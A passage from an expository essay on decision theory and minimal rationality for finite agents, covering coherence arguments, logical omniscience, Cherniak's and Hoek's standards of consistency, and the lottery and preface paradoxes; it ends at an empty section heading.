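# Minimal Rationality for Agents with Degrees of Belief and Preference

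## Full coherence and why finite agents fall short of it

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires fit together and how they bear on its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The standard theory describes agents whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who always prefer the option with the highest expected value. No person meets that standard, and nothing with limited time and memory could. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have therefore proposed weaker standards that an imperfect agent might satisfy. This section starts with the full standard because the weaker ones are relaxations of it.

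### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent desires an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to that outcome. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

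In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone planning a long walk has credence 0.6 in rain and must decide whether to take an umbrella.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

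The walker should take the umbrella if the utilities of being wet, encumbered and free are 0, 5 and 10. If they are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities must therefore reflect the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured those distances with lotteries, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. The walker compares carrying the umbrella for certain with a gamble that ends either free and dry or wet. The measurement is the chance of the good ending at which the walker is indifferent between the two options. That chance is one half with the first set of utilities and one third with the second. The walker's credence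 in a dry day, 0.4, lies between them, so the two sets give opposite advice. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

### The axioms

Full coherence has one part for credences and one for preferences. Credences are coherent when they obey three axioms of probability:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1.
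3. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

It follows that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, and that if one claim entails another, an agent must not be more confident of the first than of the second. If the second axiom covers every logical truth, the requirement about entailment applies however long the proof is, which makes it hard for finite agents to meet.

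Von Neumann and Morgenstern used four conditions on preferences. Completeness means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Independence means that adding the same chance of the same third prize to two options doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.

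In 1944 they proved that preferences over lotteries meet these four conditions exactly when there are utilities such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is a representation theorem, a proof that credences, utilities or both can describe any preferences that meet certain axioms. Their theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage started instead from preferences among acts whose results depend on an uncertain world. He proved that if those preferences meet a longer list of axioms, they fix both the utilities and a single set of credences. Preferences can indicate credences because someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails is presumably more confident of heads.

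### Bets, trades and accuracy

There are three standard arguments that an agent ought to be coherent.

The oldest argument goes back to Ramsey and concerns bets. It needs a premise linking credence to betting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states roughly as follows: an agent with credence 0.6 in a claim finds it acceptable to pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will therefore pay 0.60 for a bet on each. Exactly one bet wins, so the agent pays 1.20, gets back 1, and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent and together certain to lose, is a Dutch book. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both bets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1.

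Any violation of the axioms makes such a book possible. In 1955, R. S. Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets at prices that obey the axioms guarantees a loss. Without the converse, the argument would have little force, because coherence would offer no protection against a guaranteed loss.

Losing money cannot be what is wrong with incoherence, because an incoherent agent can decline to bet, and it is certain to win if a clumsy bookmaker takes the wrong side of every wager. Alan Hájek has built a mirror-image "Czech Book" argument from that second possibility. Ramsey's diagnosis was that such an agent's choices would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The two weather bets together guarantee a payment of 1, but the agent values that payment at 1.20 when it is split into two bets. On this reading, the Dutch book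 is a symptom of a fault in how the agent evaluates its options.

That argument is better, but it still assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. A traveller with four dollars who needs two for the bus might gladly risk two on either of two bets but refuse to take both. Brian Hedden has pointed out a further gap. A price of 0.60 is usually called fair because the expected gain is zero, but that calculation uses 0.4 as the chance of losing. This agent's credence in losing is 0.6. If it used both of its actual credences, the expected gain would be 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12, and it would turn the bet down. The premise about betting therefore already assumes part of the coherence that the argument is meant to establish.

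The second argument is about preferences. Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* retells John Broome's case of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because Rome bores him, and mountaineering to home because staying home would be cowardly. Suppose Maurice holds a ticket for the mountains and will pay one euro to swap what he has for anything he prefers to it. He pays to swap the mountains for Rome, then Rome for home, then home for the mountains. He ends up with the ticket he started with and three euros less, and the same trades can begin again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with something worse than it had.

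Maurice has a decent defence, however. He can say that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is the mountains but not when it is Rome. If these are different outcomes, his preferences contain no cycle. But the defence is too easy if anyone may use it at will, since describing outcomes finely enough would remove any cycle. Whether a money pump reveals a fault therefore depends partly on which differences between outcomes the agent really cares about.

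The third argument concerns distance from the truth rather than bets or trades. A credence's score is the square of its distance from the ideal value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower totals are better. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain total 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. An agent's credences have this defect, called accuracy dominance, when some other credences are closer to the truth in every possible case.

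On a graph with credence in rain on one axis and credence in no rain on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line, and moving to the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), brings the agent closer to both ends. The general theorem covers every continuous measure of accuracy on which an agent with coherent credences always expects them to score best. On any such measure, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) traces the theorem to work by Savage and Bruno de Finetti in the 1970s. However, Ben Levinstein has shown that the argument fails if the importance of being right about a claim varies with how the world turns out.

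Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On a dry day, the coherent credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain score 1.62, about three times as bad as the incoherent agent's 0.52. The theorem shows that the incoherent credences have an avoidable flaw, but it gives no reason to think that a coherent agent knows more about the weather.

### The remote digit of pi

Each argument about credence contains a phrase like "whatever happens" or "in every possible case". This is harmless for rain, where anyone can list the cases, but it becomes a problem when the agent does not know which cases are possible.

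Savage saw the difficulty in his own theory. In a passage that accompanies a paper by the philosopher Ian Hacking, he considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so complying fully with the theory would mean computing it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. Hacking observed that the problem is entirely general, and proposed judging credences against what the agent has so far ruled out instead of what logic rules out.

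The full theory gives an odd verdict here. A sensible person who has not done the computation might give credence 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits. These credences add up to 1 and seem faultless. But if the digit is in fact 3, then "the digit is 3" is a mathematical truth and, on the strong reading of the second axiom, should have credence 1. A bookmaker who has done the computation can buy from this person, for 0.10, a bet that pays 1 if the digit is 3, and the person's loss of 0.90 is then mathematically certain. On the squared measure, the person's credences score 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, while credence 1 in the digit 3 and 0 in the rest would score 0, the best possible score.

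The person could respond by picking a digit and becoming certain of it. That gives one chance in ten of a perfect score and nine in ten of a score of 2, so by their own credences the expected score is 1.8, twice as bad as keeping the even spread. The even spread is certain to violate the theory, while a lucky guess would satisfy it, but the even spread is clearly the better response to the person's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books makes the same point about unproved logical claims, where an intermediate credence may reflect the evidence better than an extreme one. Having no opinion at all would also avoid the violation, but it is hard to see why that would be more rational.

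If the second axiom required credence 1 only for the tautologies of elementary propositional logic, the person would not need to be certain of facts about pi. But satisfying the axioms would then no longer rule out sure loss, because someone could satisfy all three and still lose for certain by betting against "if b has the property F, then something has F". Even elementary tautologies also become harder to recognise as they get longer.

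Pi is the cleanest example, but there are others. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a £100 prize for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone can say "181 and 457", and the answer follows from simple facts that everyone is sure of, but hardly anyone could win the prize. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one side has a winning strategy or both can force a draw, so a game between two ideal players who cared only about winning would end before the first move, in an agreed draw or a resignation.

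Finite agents forget things, whereas an ideal agent would never lose anything it had learned with certainty. It would still know what it had for dinner on every day of its life. Finite agents also lack the storage for a full set of credences. Fifty logically independent claims, far fewer than a human has opinions about, combine into 2⁵⁰ possible ways for the world to be, which is more than a thousand trillion. Without simplifying assumptions, the agent needs a number for practically every one. Computer scientists can shrink this list, chiefly by treating many claims as probabilistically independent of one another, but even the simplified problems are usually too hard to solve exactly.

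A defender of the standard theory can fairly reply that it concerns which act an agent chooses and doesn't require the agent to calculate. Habits, plans and rules of thumb may lead to the best act with little effort, and a musician who stopped to work out the expected utility of the next note would ruin the performance. This answers the crude objection that the theory demands constant calculation, but it doesn't help the person betting on pi, who has no habit that delivers the digit. It also makes the position stranger. If working out which of two acts is better lowers utility at all, for example by taking time, then doing the better act straight away has a higher expected utility than working it out first. An agent that already knows every logical consequence of its evidence never needs to stop and think, so a theory built for such an agent is a poor source of advice on when to do so.

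### Three jobs for a weaker condition

The person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain could find the problem by adding the two numbers. This is a manifest inconsistency, meaning a conflict among attitudes that the agent could notice with little or no reasoning. The bettor on pi has no manifest inconsistency. Most proposals for a weaker standard try to draw a line somewhere between these two cases, but where it should go depends on the standard's purpose.

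One job is to say what it takes to be an agent at all. Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that we work out what people believe and want by finding attitudes that make sense of what they do, and Lewis thought it nearly true by definition that rational agents maximise expected utility. Taken strictly, this would make ordinary people unintelligible, since they often break the axioms. Buchak suggests finding the coherent preferences closest to the agent's actual ones and reading the beliefs and desires off those. On this method, someone who usually gets up at seven to run but sometimes sleeps through the alarm still prefers to exercise in the morning. Interpretation fails only when no coherent preferences are close to the actual ones. Minimal rationality, the least consistency and inference an agent needs to count as having beliefs and desires, belongs to this job and has to be lenient. Buchak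 concedes that the method leaves no room for beliefs that really are inconsistent. In the weather case, it would hide the fault that the Dutch book exposes.

A standard of rationality can also be used to judge when an agent deserves criticism. For this purpose, leniency is not in itself a merit, and it matters a great deal what the agent could reasonably have noticed. The weather bettor and the pi bettor are both agents who violate the axioms, but only the weather bettor is open to criticism.

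A weaker condition may also help determine when a decision-theoretic model applies, which depends on the modeller's purpose as much as on the agent. In the umbrella example, the walker with incoherent credences has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A modeller who starts from the credence in rain, and fills in 0.4 for no rain, gets 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, and so predicts that the walker will take it. A modeller who starts from the credence in no rain gets 5 and 6, and predicts the opposite. If being dry and free is worth 20 instead of 10, leaving the umbrella comes to 8 or 12, both above 5. The incoherence then makes no difference to the choice, so the model fits the walker in this decision but not in the first.

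José Luis Bermúdez has argued that no single version of decision theory can guide action, assess agents, and explain and predict what they do. Buchak (2009), in a review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds this mostly convincing but doubts the further claim that the theory therefore cannot do any of the three. One of the cases where these tasks conflict is a choice about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a gamble on saving everyone, yet they prefer the gamble when the same certain option is described as 400 deaths. A theorist has to treat the two descriptions as different options to predict these choices, but may well have to treat them as the same option to assess them.

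Anyone applying decision theory to an imperfect agent must therefore choose a condition suited to the task, then work out how to tell from the agent's choices and reports whether the agent meets it.

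## The least consistency that having beliefs and aims requires

An agent must meet the weakest of these conditions to have beliefs and desires at all. In practice, this condition also comes first, because an agent that fails it has no credences or utilities to model.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave an early account in *Minimal Rationality* (1981), which begins with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches the opponent run to the hiding place. The trick works because the opponent wants to keep the photograph and believes that fire would destroy it. Cherniak asks how rational the opponent must be for predictions from such beliefs and desires to succeed.

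### Some, but not all

Cherniak answers with three conditions. An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would:

- attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that by its own lights would tend to satisfy its desires;
- make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that would help it choose such actions;
- remove some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose among its beliefs.

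An agent can act on its beliefs only if it also draws some inferences from them and keeps them to some degree consistent. Suppose someone who lives below a dam believes that the dam will break if it rains, and also that it is raining. If this person never concludes that the dam will break, those beliefs cannot lead them to flee, and they could flee only on a whim. Consistency is needed for a similar reason. If there were no limit to the conflicts among an agent's beliefs, the agent might also hold the opposite of any belief and act on that instead.

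Cherniak argues that having beliefs requires some rationality by ruling out theories that require none and theories that require perfect rationality. A theory that requires none might hold that people believe whatever they would affirm. Bertrand Russell held a version of this in which the affirming is private, so that a belief is a thought that comes with a feeling of assent. On such a theory, Holmes could learn that his opponent wants the photograph and thinks the house is on fire, and still have no reason to expect the opponent to run to the hiding place rather than take a nap. Attributing beliefs explains nothing if any behaviour may follow from them. No finite creature satisfies a theory that requires every useful inference. In 1981 nobody knew whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Many people badly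 wanted to know, but nobody took their failure to find out as a sign that they didn't believe the axioms.

The argument works if we predict people by their beliefs and desires, which is hard to deny, but "some" covers an enormous range. Cherniak sees that it is too weak in one way, because a creature that moves at random will eventually do a few things that suit any beliefs and desires we attribute to it. He therefore adds that the agent must not attempt too many unsuitable actions. He also reads all the conditions as claims about what the agent *would* do, so a record of lucky actions cannot satisfy them.

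An agent must make some inferences to have beliefs, but no particular inference is required. An agent that misses one kind can make up for it with others, much as an English speaker needs to know some words but could manage without almost any given one. *Minimal Rationality* leaves open whether the most obvious inferences are exceptions, such as modus ponens, which goes from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". In a companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), Cherniak goes further and holds that there is no particular inference an agent must be able to make, because which inferences are easy depends on the creature. People find it easier to turn "if p then q" into "if not q then not p" than to follow an argument with nested uses of "all" and "some", but very little of this ordering can be shown to hold for every possible agent.

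Daniel Dennett, whose own theory ties belief to ideal rationality, asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfection. Cherniak replies that the psychology of the particular subject guides it, especially which inferences the subject finds feasible and how its memory works. The resulting standard is still vague, but he defends the vagueness with an example. Someone about to sit on an antique chair needs to be warned that it is fragile, even though there is no time to measure how much weight would break it.

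Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes how memory limits reasoning. People can think about roughly six items at once. Only beliefs among those items can serve as premises or be checked for conflicts, while the rest stay in long-term memory, filed by subject. For example, Smith knows that flames ignite gasoline and that the match in his hand has a flame, yet he holds it near a gasoline tank to see whether the tank is empty. Cherniak's explanation is that Smith filed the match under sources of light and the danger under ways of starting fires. A more serious case comes from microbiology. For at least a decade before the discovery of penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould leaves clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing. They treated the first fact as laboratory lore about contamination and the second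 as theory, and did not consider that mould might release something that stops bacteria.

The same person is therefore held to two standards, a lenient one for stored beliefs and a stricter one for manifest inconsistencies, which are those among beliefs he has in mind together. Smith can have both beliefs and miss the danger while they are stored apart. If he seemed to have both in mind and still saw no danger, we would doubt that he did have both in mind, or that he was sincere. Cherniak argues that the stricter standard applies to any creature with this kind of memory, not just to humans. Stored beliefs do not interact, so conflicts build up among them, and the creature can repair these only when the conflicting beliefs come to mind together. If it reasoned no better about the beliefs it had in mind than about the stored ones, it would soon fail even the lenient standard.

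Cherniak thinks a person *ought* to make all the inferences that are both feasible and apparently useful, but even the stricter standard requires less than that. A person might prove "if p then q" in the morning and "p" in the afternoon, then fail to see that "q" follows, even though they need it to finish the proof. The mistake deserves criticism, but the person still believes p.

Economists often defend ideal rationality by comparing it to the physics of an ideal gas, which ignores the size of molecules but is nearly right. Cherniak thinks phlogiston, the discredited fire-substance of early chemistry, is often the better comparison, because people do no better than chance at finding the ideal act in hard problems. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, makes the difference more precise by separating idealisations that only simplify quantities, which a theorist can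 reverse by putting the missing quantity back, from those that remove essential structure. On Hooker's reading, ideal rationality removes essential structure, because a theory of agents who already know every consequence of their beliefs leaves out memory, search and the choice of what to think about.

### What interpreters presuppose

Donald Davidson reached a stronger conclusion from the same starting point. He held that to attribute attitudes at all, we must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in a person's behaviour, beliefs and desires. Cherniak agrees with that sentence but thinks Davidson slips from requiring a large degree to requiring perfection. Davidson also doubted that we could clearly say what would convince us that someone, at one time, preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a. Cherniak thinks this is false, because inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation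 of what people say and do. A person may think of the three comparisons on different occasions and never consider them together.

David Lewis made the constraints on interpretation more explicit. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974) he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. One constraint is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour reasonable. Another is that he should believe roughly what a person with his history of evidence ought to. Because the interpreter looks for the best overall fit, Karl can fall short of either. This is compatible with Cherniak's conditions, but it sets no limit on how far short he can fall, since there is a best fit even when every fit is bad.

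Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, argues against Dennett that belief does not presuppose full rationality. His main evidence is an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. They showed people four cards, each with one half masked, and asked which masks they had to lift to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The right answer is to lift the masks on the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right. Only five of 128 university students gave it. Some who had chosen just the first card then saw the second one unmasked, agreed that it broke the rule, and still insisted that they had needed only the first. Stich sees nothing incoherent in saying that these people understood the question and had inconsistent beliefs about the answer. When other subjects were given a problem of the same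 logical form, checking whether every sealed envelope carried a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 succeeded.

As Stich reconstructs him, Dennett also argued from evolution that natural selection favours true beliefs and therefore favours rational ways of forming them. Stich replies that a rat made ill by radiation after eating something with a distinctive taste avoids that taste from then on, even if the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. If most illness in wild rats comes from infections that food does not carry, which Stich suspects but does not show, this way of learning usually produces false beliefs. It may still save rats' lives, since eating poison is far more dangerous than avoiding harmless food.

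Still, a flat contradiction is good evidence that an interpreter has misread someone, and Stich needs to explain why. He proposes that when we attribute beliefs, we assume the other person is similar to us. We readily accept the card mistake as a mistake because we can imagine making it, but when someone seems to believe that it is raining and not raining, we look for another reading because we cannot imagine sincerely believing that.

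None of this counts against Cherniak's weaker conditions. The students who failed the card test understood the instructions, picked cards for reasons and defended their choices, all of which required inference. But Cherniak's and Stich's accounts differ over unfamiliar minds. Suppose a creature handles long proofs easily but stumbles over steps that people find trivial. Cherniak can count it as a believer, provided that it succeeds often enough and somebody works out which inferences it finds hard. On Stich's account, the interpreter's own abilities set the limit, so a creature may not count as a believer if it reasons too differently from the interpreter, however predictable it is. Anyone who wants to apply decision theory to agents in general has reason to prefer Cherniak's account, though Stich's may better describe how people ordinarily attribute beliefs.

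### The closure puzzle

If an agent need only make "some" inferences, a modeller has little basis for predicting which ones. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek looks for a precise standard. His minimally rational agents believe every direct consequence of their beliefs and avoid every blatant inconsistency. This is stricter than Cherniak's 1981 conditions, and it needs definitions of "direct" and "blatant" that don't make the standard equivalent to ideal rationality. Edward Elliott's representation theorem for imperfect agents depends on a related notion, obvious implication.

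People do not believe all the consequences of their beliefs. Joe believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each, but he may have no opinion on whether it holds 156 eggs. King William III believed that England could avoid war with France, but he had no belief about avoiding nuclear war. People do seem to believe some consequences automatically, however. Anyone who thinks that tigers and zebras are striped thinks that tigers are striped.

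If agents believe the direct consequences of their beliefs, they also believe the direct consequences of those consequences, and so on. Since a long proof is a chain of short steps, they could end up believing its conclusion too. Hoek's remedy is to count a step as direct only if it takes no effort, so that even a thousand steps together take none. Inferring one half of a conjunction from the whole is the best candidate for such a step.

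But there is a second way to collapse, which Hoek calls the puzzle about closure. It starts from a common theory of belief, on which to believe something is to rule out certain possibilities. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same possibilities then express the same belief. Applied to Joe, the argument runs:

1. Joe believes A, that there are thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each.
2. A entails B, that there are 156 eggs.
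3. A is therefore true in exactly the same possibilities as "A and B".
4. Sentences true in the same possibilities express the same belief, so Joe believes "A and B".
5. Whoever believes a conjunction believes each half, so Joe believes B.

The same argument applies to any consequence of any single belief, so a theorist must reject step 4, reject step 5, or accept that Joe already believes there are 156 eggs. Step 5 looks as easy as any inference could be, and the third option abandons the attempt to describe agents with limited reasoning ability.

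The usual response is to reject step 4 by treating beliefs as sentences, so that A and "A and B" are different beliefs because their wording differs. This blocks the argument but doesn't settle which consequences of a belief count as direct. It isn't clear whether "B or A" should count as a direct consequence of "A or B". "It's evening" seems to follow directly from "it's 8:30 pm", but the two sentences share no grammatical form that a rule could use.

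### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek rejects step 4 for a different reason. He holds that a belief answers a particular question, so two beliefs can be true in the same possibilities and still differ because they answer different questions. A question divides the possibilities into cells, one for each complete answer, and a partial answer is a set of cells. One question is *part* of another if every complete answer to the second settles the first. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?"

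Two rules define minimal rationality. First, an agent with a view on a question believes exactly what that view entails about each part of the question. Second, no agent believes the absurd answer to the trivial question, which draws no distinctions. By the first rule, believing that it is 13 March includes believing that it is March. But believing that a wall is blue doesn't include believing "either the wall is blue or there is something wrong with the lights", because that answers a larger question that also concerns the lights. King William had no view on nuclear war because he could not yet distinguish nuclear wars from other wars.

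On this view, an agent can learn just by thinking of a new question, without any new information. Hoek illustrates this with a puzzle from psychology. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married one? In a survey by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86% of people said there was no way to tell, but the answer is yes. If Kate is married, then Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one. If she is unmarried, then she is, since she is looking at George. Most people did not think to ask whether Kate is married. An agent with views on every question would be ideally rational, and finite agents fall short because they cannot ask every question.

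It is less clear that the inferences Hoek's first rule requires take no effort. Whether Joe must know the total number of eggs depends on how he holds his belief. If "thirteen cartons" and "a dozen in each" answer separate questions, the total is part of neither answer, and he need not know it. But suppose he has a view on the single question "How many cartons are there, and how many eggs are in each?" A complete answer fixes the total, so by the first rule he believes that there are 156 eggs without multiplying anything. The same would hold if both numbers had thirty digits. Mathematics causes trouble for the second rule too. If a remote digit of pi is the same in every possibility, then the question "What is the digit?" does not distinguish between possibilities, and every wrong answer is the absurd one, which is true in none of them. Nobody minimally rational could then believe a wrong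 guess. A defender could add personal possibilities, which are ways things could be that the agent has not yet ruled out by evidence or reasoning.

### Conflicts that an agent can miss

An agent can have inconsistent beliefs without believing a contradiction. Joe believes that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that the party is on Wednesday. His diary shows nothing for Wednesday, so he also believes that he is free then. These beliefs are inconsistent, but he doesn't believe the contradiction that he is free on Wednesday and has a party to go to then. If agents always believed the conjunction of their beliefs, he would believe it. A theorist who accepts that rule and holds that no one can believe a contradiction must deny that Joe could have all three beliefs.

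Hoek weakens the rule so that agents conjoin two beliefs when the question one answers is part of the question the other answers. A blatant inconsistency is then a conflict over something that several beliefs address. For example, "Jill and Jack are over twenty-one" and "Jane and Jill are under eighteen" are blatantly inconsistent because both settle whether Jill is an adult. Joe's three beliefs answer three separate questions, so their inconsistency is what Hoek calls opaque.

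Beliefs can also conflict opaquely even when they overlap. Hoek's example is someone who believes that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob taller than Cob, and Cob taller than Hob. Each pair of beliefs has a person in common, but no single belief rules out any particular height for anyone, so the beliefs don't conflict over any one person's height. He compares the result to an Escher print, where each small region makes sense but the regions don't fit together into a coherent whole.

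The example works only if there is no greatest or least height. Suppose people can only be short, medium or tall. Hob is taller than Nob, so Nob isn't tall. Nob is taller than Cob, so Nob is medium and Cob is short. But then Cob can't be taller than Hob. Each step carries a conclusion about a person from one belief to another belief about the same person. Hoek's rules treat such steps as requiring no effort, so the inconsistency is blatant. If heights come in whole centimetres up to some maximum, the same reasoning lowers the greatest possible height a centimetre at a time until no height is left for anyone, and the rules treat those hundreds of steps as requiring no effort too. Hoek intends the theory for finite reasoners whose questions have finitely many answers, so it needs a different example. One is the beliefs that exactly one of Ann and Bob is coming, exactly one of Bob and Cat, and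 exactly one of Cat and Ann. These cannot all be true, but each leaves open whether any given person will come.

Hoek draws a sharp line between two kinds of conflict. A modeller could use it to find the conflicts that come to light when an agent compares its opinions on the questions they share, but the line doesn't separate what takes effort from what doesn't.

### Separate compartments

Lewis explained inconsistent belief differently, using himself as an example. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he suggested that his beliefs had been divided into fragments. Each fragment was consistent, and different ones guided him on different occasions, but none contained all three beliefs.

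Cherniak similarly describes memory as a filing system. Human memory is too large to search all of it for each decision, and a random search would be useless. Storing beliefs by subject lets a person find most of the relevant ones quickly, but it also makes them miss connections between subjects. Very large files would take too long to search, while very small ones would too often leave out relevant beliefs. On this account, a memory that works well overall still allows some inconsistency.

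Hoek objects that fragments are too independent. If one fragment places no constraint on another, a person may believe p in one and not-p in the next, so we can no longer infer anything about what they do not believe from what they do believe. Requiring any two fragments to agree would prevent this, but it is hard to say why the requirement should stop at two and not cover any four or five. Another objection concerns Robert Stalnaker's suggestion that deduction consists in joining separate fragments. Hoek uses a version of arithmetic with nine axioms, so on this suggestion it takes eight joinings to derive either 3 × 5 = 5 × 3 or Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove.

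The second objection seems decisive against joining as a measure of difficulty. The first is weaker when we know something about the fragments. Anyone who can guess how Smith organizes his beliefs about matches can understand his mistake with the match, and even predict it. Hoek's rules give no firm verdict on Princeton, because Lewis would have used the same words, "the two are parallel", whichever of two questions they answered. If they answer "Are they parallel?", his inconsistency is opaque and allowed. If they answer "Which way does each of them run?", it is blatant and no minimally rational person could have it.

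If an agent's mind is fragmented, someone building a decision model needs a separate set of credences for each kind of situation and a way to tell which set is active. On Hoek's picture, a single body of opinion guides the agent in every situation, but its parts agree only where the questions they answer overlap.

### Confident opinions that cannot all be true

All these proposals concern beliefs that an agent either has or lacks. Decision theory works with credences, and the standard doesn't carry over directly. If an opinion counts as confident when its credence is at least some threshold t, say 0.9, an agent whose credences obey the probability axioms can still have confident opinions that are jointly inconsistent.

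In a fair lottery with ten tickets and exactly one winner, a coherent agent has credence 0.9 that any given ticket will lose. The agent is confident of each of these ten claims, but they cannot all be true. Pacuit (2011), in *Rationality*, gives the usual version with a million tickets, where the credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999999. Raising the threshold for confidence to that level does not avoid the inconsistency, and if it is raised further, a larger lottery produces the same problem.

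David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) concerns an author who believes every claim in a new book but, having had errors in earlier books pointed out, also believes that at least one claim in this one is false. If the book makes 300 independent claims and the author has credence 0.99 in each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the author should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. Makinson concluded that the author is "being rational even though inconsistent". Decades later, in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, he looked for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs. Littlejohn (2024) defends the view that, for at least one important notion of belief, a thinker can rationally keep such a set even while knowing that it entails a contradiction.

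Cherniak noticed that whether someone can sensibly say "One of my beliefs is false" depends on how many beliefs they have. It is absurd from someone with a single belief and nearly as bad from someone with two, but sensible from someone with a vast number. Coherent credences give an exact bound on how many opinions an agent must have before those opinions can be inconsistent. Suppose an agent has n opinions, each with credence at least t. The credence that any given one is false is at most 1 − t, so the credence that at least one is false is at most the sum of these, n(1 − t). If the opinions cannot all be true, a coherent agent has credence 1 that at least one is false. The opinions can therefore be inconsistent only if n(1 − t) is at least 1.

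At a threshold of t = 0.9, each opinion has at most a 0.1 probability of being false. For nine opinions these probabilities add up to at most 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is less than 1, so any nine are consistent. With ten opinions the sum can reach 1, and they can be inconsistent. In a fair ten-ticket lottery with one winner, for example, each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing, but the ten opinions that each ticket will lose can't all be true.

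| Lowest credence in each opinion | Most opinions that must be consistent | Fewest that can be inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 100 |

In 1999, James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens used this relationship to estimate how high a credence someone needs in order to believe something, based on the smallest lottery for which that person believes of each ticket that it will lose. The same arithmetic explains why conjoining beliefs can go wrong. If two claims each have a credence of 0.9, the credence that both are true is guaranteed to be only at least 0.8. With three such claims the guaranteed minimum is 0.7, and with ten it is zero. Makinson therefore treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule, usable in moderation. Wheeler (2005), in *On the structure of rational acceptance*, wants a theory that can represent the acceptance of claims that are less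 than certain, and also a logic in which whatever follows from accepted claims is itself acceptable. He thinks Hawthorne and Bovens's framework provides only the first.

Under Hoek's rules, the ten opinions that a given ticket will lose all answer one question, "Which ticket will win?", so a minimally rational agent who believed each of them would also believe their conjunction, that no ticket will win. The opinions therefore clash blatantly, whether the lottery has two tickets or a million. A defender can say that people don't strictly believe that their ticket will lose and only think it very likely. That may be right about the word "believe", but then the condition applies to a narrower attitude than high credence, and using it to test credences requires further argument.

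### Whether the small conflicts are the noticeable ones

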